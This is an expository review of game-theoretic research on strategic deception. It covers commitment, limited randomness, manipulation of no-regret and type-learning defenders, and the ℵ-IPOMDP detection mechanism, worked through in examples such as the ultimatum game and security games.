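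Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that committing to a mixed strategy is advantageous in two-player games generally. Their earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), finds that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval. In generic games, which have no coincidental ties between payoffs, the interval shrinks to a single number at least as high as the leader's payoff in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) finds that in non-degenerate games the leader must randomise to gain from committing. If the best commitment is to a single action, that action and the follower's best response already form an equilibrium, so the leader could have got the same payoff without committing.

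These results assume that the follower sees the commitment, that the leader can't go back on it, and that the follower responds optimally. The last assumption probably holds better for a capable deceiver than for a careless one. The leader also has to know the follower's payoffs to choose the right odds. If a weak signaller valued avoiding attack at 3 instead of 2, it would get 3 by defending and only 2.53 by retreating. It would therefore defend, and the target would again be right only 90% of the time. The commitment also has to be credible, because once a signaller has retreated, the target knows that the signaller is weak and would prefer to attack for certain. A later section covers credibility.

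### What a bigger machine gains

A deceiver with more memory or computing power might find a pattern in the defender's supposedly random choices. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studies this with simple machines that repeat a zero-sum game for ever. Each machine has a fixed number of states and takes a particular action in each one, and the opponent's action determines its next state. A player can choose its machine at random before the game, but the machine itself makes no random choices.

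A defender limited to *n* states can draw *n* actions at random using its safe odds and build a machine that repeats them in order. The deceiver's machine then has to identify which sequence it faces. Ben-Porath proves that the deceiver's advantage disappears as *n* grows if the logarithm of its number of states grows more slowly than *n*, so even *n*¹⁰ states give it no advantage in the limit.

The deceiver does win with a vastly larger machine, one with about exp(*cn* ln *n*) states, where *c* is a constant. Such a machine can contain a reply to every machine the defender might have built. It observes the defender's play until it has identified the defender's machine, then plays the matching reply for ever. The defender gets only what it could have guaranteed without randomising.

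*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) locates the threshold more precisely. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. To predict a machine with *n* states almost perfectly, the deceiver needs about 2ⁿ states, or roughly 10³⁰ when *n* is 100. With around 1.999ⁿ states, the deceiver already wins nearly every round, so there is no sudden change at the threshold. Neyman and Spencer leave open how much the deceiver gains with a smaller exponential advantage.

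These numbers overstate the defender's safety. A device with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so a deceiver could record the defender's 100 coin flips in a notebook and predict the next cycle. Repeating a random sequence protects the defender only from opponents that can't store all of it. Making fresh random choices in every round would avoid this problem.

### Randomness the opponent can predict

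Fresh randomness may be in short supply, and people are bad at producing random-looking sequences in their heads. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows that the safe strategy for *n* rounds of matching pennies needs *n* random bits, one for each round. If the defender has only *n*(1 − *γ*) bits, an opponent that knows its strategy can win at least *γ* per round on average. If the defender has 60 bits for 100 rounds, such an opponent can win at least 40 rounds' worth of stakes.

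The opponent first lists all 2⁶⁰ sequences of actions that the defender's 60 bits could produce. Each round, it predicts the action that most of the remaining sequences call for, then crosses out the sequences that were wrong. If all the remaining sequences agree, it is certain to win the round. If they are evenly split, it wins nothing on average but crosses out half the list, which uses up one of the defender's bits. Uneven splits give it some of both. Budinich and Fortnow show that the expected winnings and the expected number of bits used up add up to at least 1 per round. Over 100 rounds, the total is at least 100, and since at most 60 of that can be bits, the opponent's expected winnings are at least 40.

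*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) shows that the need for randomness extends to all two-player zero-sum games. If equilibrium play requires *β* random bits in one round, it requires at least *βn* over *n* rounds.

An opponent with limited computing power may be unable to use this method, because it means working through 2⁶⁰ sequences, and each extra bit doubles that number. The defender can then use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient program can tell from a truly random one. Such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but if they do, a short secret seed is enough to protect the defender from any efficient opponent. This defence depends on the opponent's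 computing power being limited, whereas true random draws are safe against any opponent that can't see them.

Hubáček and colleagues show that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient opponent can beat any defender whose number of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This requires a game in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as its others. The proven gain is small, because the opponent plays its own safe odds until it has learned enough about the defender's random bits to predict one move, and the proof counts only its profit from that round. Their paper leaves open how much more an efficient opponent could win.

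### Games in which both sides can gain

In games with shared gains, players sometimes need far less randomness. Hubáček and colleagues give an example in which each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate, but a player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 6. Each can also punish the other, and both get −3 if the punished player keeps cooperating. In one equilibrium, any betrayal would bring punishment for the rest of the game, so the players cooperate until the last round and then flip one coin each. *Playing repeated games with sublinear randomness* (2023) characterises all games that have an equilibrium whose randomness does not grow with the number of rounds.

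The same example shows how weak a maximin guarantee can be. Each player could earn 3 per round by cooperating, but can guarantee itself only −3, because the other can always punish it. Preparing for the worst makes sense in a zero-sum game, because an opponent pursuing its own interests is also trying to do the defender as much harm as possible. *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* points out that this argument does not carry over to other games, where one player is not generally trying to minimise the other's reward.

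The receiver in the ultimatum game cannot guarantee itself more than 0, because the sender can offer 0 in every round, and the receiver then gets 0 whether it accepts or refuses. It can never get less than 0, so all of its strategies are maximin strategies, including the one that lets the sender's disguise deceive it. The receiver therefore cannot use maximin reasoning to decide which offers to refuse.

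Commitment could help the receiver more. If the receiver could bind itself to refuse any offer below 0.4, a threshold sender that responded optimally would offer 0.4, since even one that wants to keep at least 0.5 would rather keep 0.6 than get nothing. Against a sender that really was random, the receiver would lose about 0.05 per round by refusing low offers.

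## How defenders who learn can be manipulated

The receiver has to know roughly what the sender wants before it can pick a good threshold for refusing offers. A defender without that knowledge can try to learn from experience, either by tracking which of its own actions have worked best or by inferring the opponent's preferences from what the opponent does. Both methods rely on past behaviour to predict the future, so a deceiver that knows how the defender learns can mislead it by choosing its own actions accordingly.

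Learning theorists judge a rule for choosing actions by its regret, which is how much better the defender could have done in hindsight. Let *rₜ*(*j*) be what action *j* would have earned in round *t*, and let *bₜ* be the action the defender took. External regret compares the defender's total with that of the best single action:

External regret = max over *j* of Σₜ [*rₜ*(*j*) − *rₜ*(*bₜ*)]

Swap regret compares it with the best consistent replacement. A swap function π names a substitute for each action, for example "Middle whenever I played Right":

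Swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [*rₜ*(π(*bₜ*)) − *rₜ*(*bₜ*)]

A no-regret rule has an average external regret per round that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds *T* grows, whatever the opponent does. A no-swap-regret rule does the same for swap regret. The best-known no-regret rule is exponential weights, also called Hedge or multiplicative weights, which makes an action more likely the more it would have earned so far. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) bounds the rule's average external regret by 2√(ln *k*/*T*) for *k* actions with payoffs between 0 and 1. With three actions, that is about 0.07 after 1,000 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000. The rule has to randomise, because an opponent that could predict each action could arrange for that action to earn 0 and all the others 1.

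### Training the defender first

Exponential weights belongs to a class of "mean-based" rules, which almost never play an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that an opponent can exploit every rule in this class. In the paper's game, the deceiver chooses the row and the defender chooses the column. The deceiver's payoff comes first in each cell, and 0.1 represents a small positive number.

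| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The deceiver gets 2 if it plays Bottom against Right, but if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the defender answers with Middle and the deceiver gets −2. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 whether the defender plays Left or Right. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

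The deceiver does better by changing its behaviour halfway through 1,000 rounds, playing Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. For simplicity, suppose the defender starts with Left and always plays the action with the highest total so far.

| After round | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | Defender plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
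| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (game over) |

By the end of the first half, Left has a small lead and Middle a large deficit. Once the deceiver switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds and the defender moves to Right. Middle is by then the best reply and gains 1 every round, but it needs 500 rounds to make up its deficit, and the game ends first. The deceiver earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, for an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

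The defender finishes with a total of 0. No single action played in every round would have earned it more, so its external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 450, because Middle would have earned 1 in each of the 450 rounds when the defender played Right.

The deceiver can fix this plan in advance without seeing what the defender does, but finding the best plan is harder. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that no efficient method can compute a near-optimal strategy against exponential weights in every game, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This does little to protect the defender, since a crude plan in two halves already beats the Stackelberg value here.

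Hiding the learning rule may not help much either. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) considers a deceiver that knows only a list of rules its opponent might be using, all "count-based" and with limited memory. By experimenting, the deceiver can secure about half of the payoff it could get if it knew the rule, minus what it loses while learning, which becomes negligible in a long game. A follower using the UCB1 rule has a similar weakness. It picks the action with the highest estimated payoff after adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a leader can shape those estimates before changing its own play.

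### Selling to a buyer that learns

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) found the same weakness in auctions. A seller offers one item per round to a single buyer, whose value for it changes at random. The value is 1/4 in 50% of rounds, 1/2 in 25% and 1 in 25%, averaging 1/2. A seller that posts a fixed price can earn at most 1/4 per round on average.

Suppose the buyer can bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item at a price that the seller sets and the buyer learns only after bidding. Over 1,200 rounds, the seller gives the item away for the first 600 and charges 1 for the rest. The buyer runs a mean-based rule separately for each value it might place on the item.

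- With value 1, it never pays more than the item is worth and bids 1 throughout.
- With value 1/2, it gains 1/2 each time in the free half and loses 1/2 each time afterwards. Bidding 1 keeps a positive total until the very end, so it goes on paying 1 for something worth 1/2.
- With value 1/4, it gains 1/4 each time and then loses 3/4 each time. Its savings run out after 200 of the expensive rounds, and it stops.

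The seller sells 200 items in the first 200 expensive rounds and about 200 more in the last 400, for a revenue of 400. The best fixed price would have brought in 300. By offering more bids and timing when each turns from cheap to expensive, a seller can take nearly the whole surplus, which is 600 here. The seller doesn't need to know how the buyer's values are distributed.

This auction lures the buyer into bidding more than the item is worth to it. If the buyer refuses to consider such bids, the seller can no longer take everything, but Braverman and colleagues give another auction that would bring in 350 from the same buyer. A buyer who overpays for 600 rounds can't tell from its record whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. Real bidders may be exposed to this too. Braverman and colleagues cite work by Nekipelov and co-authors in which most bidders on the search engine Bing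 behaved much as no-regret learners would. That finding doesn't show that the bidders used mean-based rules, since the safer rules below also have no regret.

### The guarantee from no swap regret

A defender with no swap regret escapes the trap in the first game because it keeps a separate record for each action it takes. When it moves from Left to Right in round 551, it starts a new record for the rounds in which it plays Right. Middle has the best total in that record almost at once, so the defender switches to Middle and the deceiver starts losing 2 per round. Blum and Mansour showed how to build such a rule from any no-regret rule by running one copy of it for each action. The resulting rule learns more slowly. With *N* actions, the standard bound on total regret rises from the order of √(*T* log *N*) to √(*TN* log *N*).

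Deng and colleagues prove that this protection is general. If *V* is the deceiver's Stackelberg value, then over *T* rounds the deceiver earns at most *VT* plus an amount that grows more slowly than *T* against any defender with no swap regret. This holds however clever the deceiver is, even if it knows the defender's rule exactly and the defender doesn't know what the deceiver wants.

The proof groups the rounds by the defender's action. Let *α* be the mixture of actions the deceiver used in the rounds where the defender played some action *b*. If another reply to *α* were clearly better than *b*, the defender would have gained a lot by switching to it in all those rounds, and its swap regret would be large. So *b* is close to a best response to *α*, except perhaps when the defender hardly ever played *b*. The deceiver therefore earned about what it would get by committing to *α* and receiving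 the best response *b*, which is at most *V*. This holds for each group of rounds, so it also holds for the average over all of them. In the worked game, the argument doesn't apply to the 450 rounds in which the defender played Right, because the deceiver played only Bottom in them and Right is not a best response to Bottom.

The protection can take a very long time to arrive. Hartline shows that a deceiver facing average swap regret *r* earns at most *V* + *Cr* per round, where *V* is the Stackelberg value and the constant *C* depends on the game and can be huge. In his example, the deceiver gets 1 if it plays Up and the defender plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets a tiny amount, say 0.01, if it plays Right against Up, and 0 otherwise. *V* is 0, because a defender that expects any chance of Up prefers Right. But a defender that plays Left against Up loses only 0.01 while the deceiver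 gains 1, so *C* is 100, and an average regret of 0.005 lets the deceiver earn up to 0.5 per round. If average regret after *T* rounds is 1/√*T*, the deceiver's possible gain takes a million rounds to fall to 0.1 per round.

In two kinds of game, any no-regret rule is enough to hold the deceiver to its Stackelberg value. In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value equals the value of the game, and the defender can hold the deceiver to that. In a game where the defender has only two actions, the gain from swapping them is the sum of the gains from replacing each with the other, so a rule with no external regret also has no swap regret.

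A defender with three or more actions needs low swap regret to be protected in every game. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a rule can be made to suffer swap regret *R*, there is a game in which a deceiver gets *R*/2 more than its Stackelberg total. In this game, the defender has the payoffs that caused the regret, and the deceiver gets half of what the defender would have gained from the best swap. A defender that responds optimally to a fixed strategy has nothing to gain from a swap, so the game's Stackelberg value is at most 0. Because the game is constructed for a specific rule, a rule with high swap regret may still be safe in the game a defender actually faces.

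### When the Stackelberg value is bad for the defender

The theorem limits what the deceiver gains but does not directly determine what the defender keeps. In the auction, the seller earns the same 1/4 per round from a fixed price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1. The buyer keeps an average surplus of 1/4 if the price is 1/4, but nothing if the price is always 1, even though the seller isn't manipulating the buyer.

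Learning even makes this outcome easier to impose. Deng and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, an opponent can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by playing one fixed strategy until the learner adapts. The deceiver therefore gets a leader's advantage without making a credible promise, because the defender responds to its record. An opponent may first have to discover which strategy to fix, and a defender with low swap regret can make that easier. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which the number of rounds an opponent needs to find its Stackelberg strategy grows polynomially with the number of actions if the learner has no swap regret, but exponentially if the learner is mean-based.

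A defender could instead choose its learning rule by how much the rule earns it. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, compare rules across all the payoffs an opponent might have. One rule dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every opponent, ignoring negligible differences, and substantially more against some. They find that exponential weights and related rules are dominated in large classes of games, but that no rule dominates a no-swap-regret rule.

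Arunachaleswaran and colleagues treat a learning rule as a menu of the long-run frequencies of action pairs that an opponent can produce by playing against it. The opponent picks the frequencies it likes best. All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu, even if they work differently, and every other no-regret rule has that menu or a larger one. A larger menu gives the opponent more ways to profit, but some of them may also benefit the learner. The researchers cite contract problems in which both sides gain when the learner uses a manipulable rule. They also find infinitely many undominated rules, so a defender with a good guess about its opponent's aims may reasonably prefer one that a deceiver could manipulate.

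If the defender knows a list of payoffs its opponent might have, it can aim to do as well as possible against the worst of them. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) gives an efficient way to compute the best learning rule for that goal.

### Private types and several learners

The swap-regret theorem also assumes that the defender has no private type. The buyer in the auction has one, its value for the item, and running a separate no-swap-regret rule for each value would not protect it. Because the buyer has only two possible bids, the rules it was already using have no swap regret, and the seller still earned 400 instead of 300.

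The buyer should regret not having acted as though its value were different. With value 1/2, it ends the game with a total of zero. If it had behaved as it does at value 1/4 and stopped after 200 expensive rounds, it would have finished about 50 ahead. Braverman and colleagues design a rule that also leaves the buyer with no regret of this kind, and prove that no seller can then do better in the long run than by posting the best fixed price. Their proof resembles the revelation principle, because a buyer that doesn't regret failing to act as if its value were lower also has no reason to report a lower value.

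Mansour and colleagues extend the idea to all games in which the learner has private types. They define polytope swap regret, which considers swaps between plans that assign an action to every type. Keeping it low again holds the opponent to its Stackelberg value. But their algorithm's running time grows with the number of plans, which is already 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for 3 actions and 10 types. They also could not show that low polytope swap regret was necessary to prevent manipulation. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) introduces a related measure, profile swap regret, and proves that keeping it low is both necessary and sufficient. Efficient algorithms can keep profile swap regret low, whereas *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) notes that minimising full swap regret in the general setting is intractable.

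A deceiver who faces several defenders may be able to manipulate them even if each has no swap regret. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers who set prices by algorithm on a marketplace whose owner wants to profit from them. The owner may gain by varying its behaviour over time. The sellers could defend themselves as a single player if they shared secret random numbers, but rivals may not trust one another, and regulators often restrict what competitors may share.

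Collina and colleagues construct rules that protect the sellers jointly without shared randomness. In every round, each seller has to compute an equilibrium of a game among the sellers, which can take impractically long. Collina and colleagues also prove that if equilibria are as hard to find as is usually assumed, no efficient rules can provide this protection in all games.

### Imitating another type

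A defender that tries to learn its opponent's preferences can fall for a simpler trick. In a security game, the defender commits to a probability of guarding each target, and the attacker sees these probabilities before choosing where to strike. The best probabilities depend on what the attacker values, so researchers have designed algorithms that try different commitments and infer the attacker's payoffs from its responses. An attacker can mislead such an algorithm by responding as if it had different preferences, much as the sender in the ultimatum game passed as random.

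Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from one on B. If the defender knows this, it guards A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. Both targets are then worth 3/4 to the attacker, who attacks A, and the defender loses 1/4 on average. (The convention is that an indifferent attacker does what the defender prefers, which the defender can bring about by shifting the odds very slightly.)

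If the attacker behaves as though A were also worth only 1, the defender learns to guard each target half the time. The attacker then strikes A and earns 3/2, twice as much as before, and the defender's loss doubles to 1/2.

The attacker's fake preferences make the game look zero-sum. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games it is always optimal for the attacker to lead the defender to a maximin strategy, which the defender could have calculated without learning anything about the attacker. Deception therefore removes the whole benefit of learning, but it cannot push the defender's payoff below its maximin value.

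In other Stackelberg games, the follower may be able to feign any payoffs. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows that such a follower can always efficiently compute the best payoffs to feign. By giving up an arbitrarily small amount of its true payoff, it can also feign payoffs that leave the leader with only one equilibrium, so the deception doesn't depend on how the leader breaks ties.

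### Making imitation unprofitable

The defender can respond by committing to a policy that fixes in advance what it will do for each type of attacker it might appear to face. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a ranger who can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher who attacks one. The poacher's type, A or B, depends on black-market prices, and the two types are equally likely.

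| Area patrolled | Area attacked | Ranger | Poacher of type A | Poacher of type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the ranger does best to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with 0 and earns the ranger 1/2. Against type B, she patrols each area half the time and gets 0. If a type-A poacher imitates type B, she therefore patrols each area half the time, and the poacher earns 1 instead of 0 by attacking area 1. The ranger then gets 0 whichever type she faces.

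The ranger can fix this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time whenever the poacher seems to be of type B. A real type-B poacher then prefers area 2, which lowers the ranger's payoff by only 0.005. A type-A poacher who wants to pass as type B must also attack area 2, where he loses on average. He does better by behaving honestly, and the ranger's average payoff rises from 0 to almost 1/4. The same method works in the example with two targets. If the defender guards target B one percentage point less than it has learned to, an attacker who is faking his preferences must attack target B to keep up the pretence. He then gets only about 1/2, instead of the 3/4 he would get by behaving honestly.

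Both remedies rely on the attacker continuing to imitate another type. A type-A poacher could behave like type B for years and then attack area 1, where he expects to gain about 1. The analysis of security games excludes this possibility on the grounds that a switch would reveal the deception. This simplification is reasonable if the defender can notice the switch and has many rounds left to respond, but noticing it does not protect the defender against a single large theft at the end.

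Good policies can also be hard to find. In general Stackelberg games with a known list of types, Gan, Xu and their co-authors prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come meaningfully close to the best policy. The task becomes tractable if the defender may choose its odds at random for each reported type and requires the policy to be incentive compatible. For security games, the other 2019 paper gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy by the paper's own measure of quality. In randomly generated games, the resulting policies did significantly better than ignoring the deception.

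Imitation sometimes helps the defender. In a prisoner's dilemma where the leader moves first, both players normally betray each other. A follower who pretends to enjoy mutual cooperation can persuade the leader to cooperate. The follower then has to cooperate too to keep up the pretence, so both end up better off. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) gives a statistical example in which the follower's manipulation partly cancels a bias in the leader's estimates.

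*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that in repeated Stackelberg games, a leader who does not know the follower's type can improve its payoff by learning, even when the follower anticipates this. The gain does not come only from the leader's power to commit. This contrasts with a well-known result from dynamic pricing, which suggests that a leader cannot learn effectively from a fully strategic follower. The 2025 paper analyses the average case, so a defender in a particular game may still learn nothing useful.

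## Detecting an unexplained opponent and withdrawing cooperation

A defender that infers its opponent's type must start from a list of possible types, and the real opponent may not be on it. The receiver in the ultimatum game could not represent the sender that deceived it, but it could have noticed that the sender fitted none of the three types on its list. Similarly, a guard ant may not understand how a parasite disguises itself as an ant, but it can see that the newcomer eats while the others work.

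*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm with two parts. The ℵ-mechanism (pronounced "aleph") makes deception harder to hide by checking whether any type on the defender's list could plausibly have produced the behaviour it has seen. If none could, the ℵ-policy makes deception less profitable by switching the defender to an out-of-belief policy, which no longer depends on its beliefs about the opponent.

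In Alon and colleagues' model, the deceiver knows in detail how the mechanism works. They argue that the mechanism can still help, because a deceiver that copied another type's behaviour perfectly would face a victim already responding well to that behaviour. To profit, the deceiver must at some point depart from it, and the victim then earns less than it expected.

### Testing each explanation

In every round, the defender runs two tests on each type on its list. One checks whether the opponent's actions are typical of that type, an idea from information theory. If a type acts with the same fixed probabilities in every round, the defender can simply count. Let *F̂*(*a*) be the share of rounds in which the opponent has taken action *a*, and *F*(*a*) the probability that the type would take it. The type passes if, for every action *a*:

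|*F̂*(*a*) − *F*(*a*)| ≤ *δF*(*a*)

A small *δ* makes this test strict, and in a short game it can make the test impossible to pass. A random sender in the ultimatum game makes each of 11 offers with probability 1/11. In 12 rounds, at least one offer must appear at least twice, so its frequency is at least 2/12, which is 83% above 1/11. With any fixed *δ* below 0.83, every sequence of 12 offers would fail, including those from random senders. Alon and colleagues therefore let *δ* vary with the number of rounds played.

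Counting also works badly for a type whose actions depend on earlier rounds, such as a threshold sender that raises its offer after a refusal. For these types, the mechanism uses gzip, an ordinary file-compression program that shrinks repetitive data more than varied data. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers that the type might have made, adding one offer to each sequence per round, and compresses them all. It then compresses the real sequence. If *c* is the real sequence's compression ratio and *q*(*δ*) is the value that a fraction *δ* of the simulated ratios fall below, the type passes if:

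*q*(*δ*) ≤ *c* ≤ *q*(1 − *δ*)

In this version, a larger *δ* makes the test stricter. The test accepts the middle 80% of simulated ratios when *δ* is 0.1, but only the middle 40% when *δ* is 0.3. Compression measures how repetitive the offers are but not how generous, so twelve offers of 0.1 compress about as well as twelve offers of 0.9.

The reward test checks whether the opponent is about as generous as expected. The receiver simulates the rewards it would have earned against each type of opponent and adds them up. A second parameter, *ω*, works like *δ* in the gzip test. At *ω* = 0.3, the receiver's actual total has to fall within the middle 40% of the simulated totals. An unexpectedly generous opponent can therefore fail too, although a designer could remove the upper limit.

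A type has to pass both tests in every round. If *Z*¹ is the result of the typicality test, *Z*² the result of the reward test and ∧ means "and", the type's status after round *t* is:

*fᵗ* = *fᵗ*⁻¹ ∧ (*Z*¹ ∧ *Z*²)

A type that fails once stays ruled out, because the model assumes that opponents do not change type during a game. Unlike Bayes' rule, the ℵ-mechanism compares each type with the evidence separately, so all of them can fail.

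The sender from the undefended game would fail quickly. Suppose it opens with 0.5 and then offers 0.1, the receiver accepts both offers, and *ω* is 0.3. A threshold sender usually opens with 0 or 0.1, so a reward of 0.5 rules out both threshold types. The random type survives the first round because a random sender's opening offer passes if it is between 0.3 and 0.7. After the second round, the receiver's total is 0.6, but a random sender's first two offers must add up to at least 0.8 to pass. No type is left, so the receiver switches policy. With the looser setting of *ω* = 0.1, the receiver would switch in about the third round.

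### What the defender does next

The defender keeps acting on its Bayesian beliefs until it has ruled out every opponent type in its model. After that, it knows only that its opponent is outside the model and may be able to predict everything the defender does. In a zero-sum game, the defender then plays its minimax strategy, which secures its maximin value.

In games with shared gains, minimax can waste the benefits of cooperation, so the defender uses a grim trigger, a policy that Alon and colleagues credit to a 1971 paper by James Friedman. The defender cooperates until the other side deviates, then refuses to cooperate for the rest of the game, even when this leaves it worse off. In the ultimatum game, the receiver refuses every remaining offer, and both players get nothing from those offers.

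The threat deters a sender that can foresee it. A DoM(1) sender simulates the receiver in full, including the ℵ-mechanism, so it can work out which offers would end the cooperation. The same ability to model the receiver that made deception possible also lets the sender predict what it would lose by deceiving. A sender that could not predict the mechanism would probably trigger it by accident. The simulated receiver always carries out the threat because the policy is built in. A later section covers whether an agent free to choose would do so.

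A grim trigger is also harsh, because all agents in these simulations choose with some noise, so an opponent may deviate by accident and still face endless retaliation. If the players could talk, a warning might be enough. Alon and colleagues base the policy on earlier work on irritation in a repeated trust game, in which highly irritated players stopped cooperating altogether.

### Results in the ultimatum game

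Alon and colleagues reran the 12-round game with a DoM(0) receiver that used the ℵ-mechanism. The results describe how particular simulated agents behaved, and the paper does not prove a limit on how much a cleverer deceiver could gain.

With *δ* = 0.1 and *ω* = 0.3, both DoM(1) senders still tried to pass as random, but they had to vary their offers instead of making only low ones. The ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. With *δ* raised to 0.3, the sender with a threshold of 0.1 set off the typicality test after six rounds, but the ratio was still lower than in the undefended game.

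A lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean the receiver earns more, because the ratio can fall while both players earn less. The gap can also remain large. If a sender offers 0.1 in every round, it keeps nine times as much as the receiver gets, and cutting that ratio by 40% would still leave the sender with more than five times as much.

The receiver's own earnings are more informative. Alon and colleagues measured them for 25 combinations of five values of *δ* and five of *ω*. (The paper's text gives 50 simulations per combination, but the caption of the results figure gives 20.) They used a "sucker payoff" of 0.1 per round as the benchmark for the receiver's earnings against the DoM(1) senders.

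| Sender | Comparison payoff per round | Receiver's average with the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | About 0.4 at low settings, and far less at high ones |
| DoM(1), threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 in most combinations, and about 0.2 in the best |
| DoM(1), threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | Below 0.1 unless *δ* and *ω* are both 0.1 |

The improvement against the low-threshold sender is small, since 0.2 is still less than half of what a random sender gives. Some combinations cut the receiver's reward by more than half compared with having no mechanism. The best combination had a low *δ*, but the right *ω* is harder to identify because Alon and colleagues recommend tight reward bounds and describe these as a small *ω*, whereas in their algorithm a small *ω* makes the bounds loose.

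The high-threshold sender engaged with the receiver only when the parameters were low. At other settings, it would have had to make offers that left it worse off by its own standard, so it triggered the mechanism early and both players earned little. Alon and colleagues count this as successful deterrence. The receiver stopped the sender from profiting but usually earned less than the sucker payoff.

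The reward test was usually the one that caught the sender. The typicality test was more likely to trigger first when the reward bounds were loose, and it tended to trigger early in the game, while the reward test triggered later. It isn't always clear which test was responsible. For *δ* = 0.1 and *ω* = 0.3, the 2024 preprint by Alon and colleagues attributes the alarm to repeated offers, while the published paper attributes it to low rewards.

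### The cost of staying inside the bounds

A sender that can simulate the mechanism can look for the most profitable offers that still pass. A random sender's 12 offers add up to 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. To pass as random to the end, the deceiving sender has to give the receiver at least the lowest total that the reward test allows. The rough figures in the table assume that the receiver accepts every offer, and they leave out the typicality test. The last two columns show how much the sender keeps beyond its threshold, which is the only money it values.

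| Setting | Receiver's total | Sender keeps | Sender's gain with threshold 0.1 | Sender's gain with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism (0.5, then 0.1 each round) | 1.6 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| *ω* = 0.1 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| *ω* = 0.2 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| *ω* = 0.3 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

At *ω* = 0.3, the low-threshold sender keeps well over half of its original gain, while the high-threshold sender loses nearly all of it. This probably explains much of the difference in how they behaved. The typicality test reduces the sender's gain further, because the sender also has to vary its offers, and some will be higher than it would like.

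By the same arithmetic, a sender can cheat less per round in a longer game, because the spread of a random sender's total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, *T*. At *ω* = 0.3, a sender that passes as random can hold back about 0.17/√*T* per round, which is about 0.05 per round in a 12-round game and less than 0.02 in a 100-round game. The bounds for repeated games with a secret shrink at the same rate, but they hold for every strategy the deceiver might use, while this calculation covers only one disguise and one test.

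The simulated low-threshold sender obeyed the bounds until they required offers that brought it no benefit. It then broke them and accepted the end of cooperation.

Alon and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The mechanism never got the sender to reveal its type. Instead, it encouraged the sender to learn a new deception, imitating the statistics of a random sender more carefully. The receiver benefited because this better imitation reduced the sender's payoff.

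### False alarms

A genuine random sender can also fail the tests. At *ω* = 0.3, it passes the first round's reward test only if its offer is between 0.3 and 0.7, so it fails with probability 6/11 (about 55%). The receiver then permanently removes the random type from its list, even though that type is correct. Loosening the setting to *ω* = 0.1 reduces the problem, but each reward test still rejects up to a fifth of random senders, and the receiver repeats the test every round and never reverses a failure.

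In the simulations, the receiver wrongly cut off a random sender with a probability below one half when both parameters were 0.1, and almost 1 when they were high. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism overly aggressive. Retaliating against a random sender is also useless, because its offers do not depend on what the receiver does. The receiver loses the money it would have been given.

Even at low settings, the receiver loses about 0.1 per round against a random sender and gains at most about 0.1 against the low-threshold deceiver. It would probably earn more without the mechanism unless it expects to meet at least as many of these deceivers as random senders. This comparison does not count any deceivers that the threat deters.

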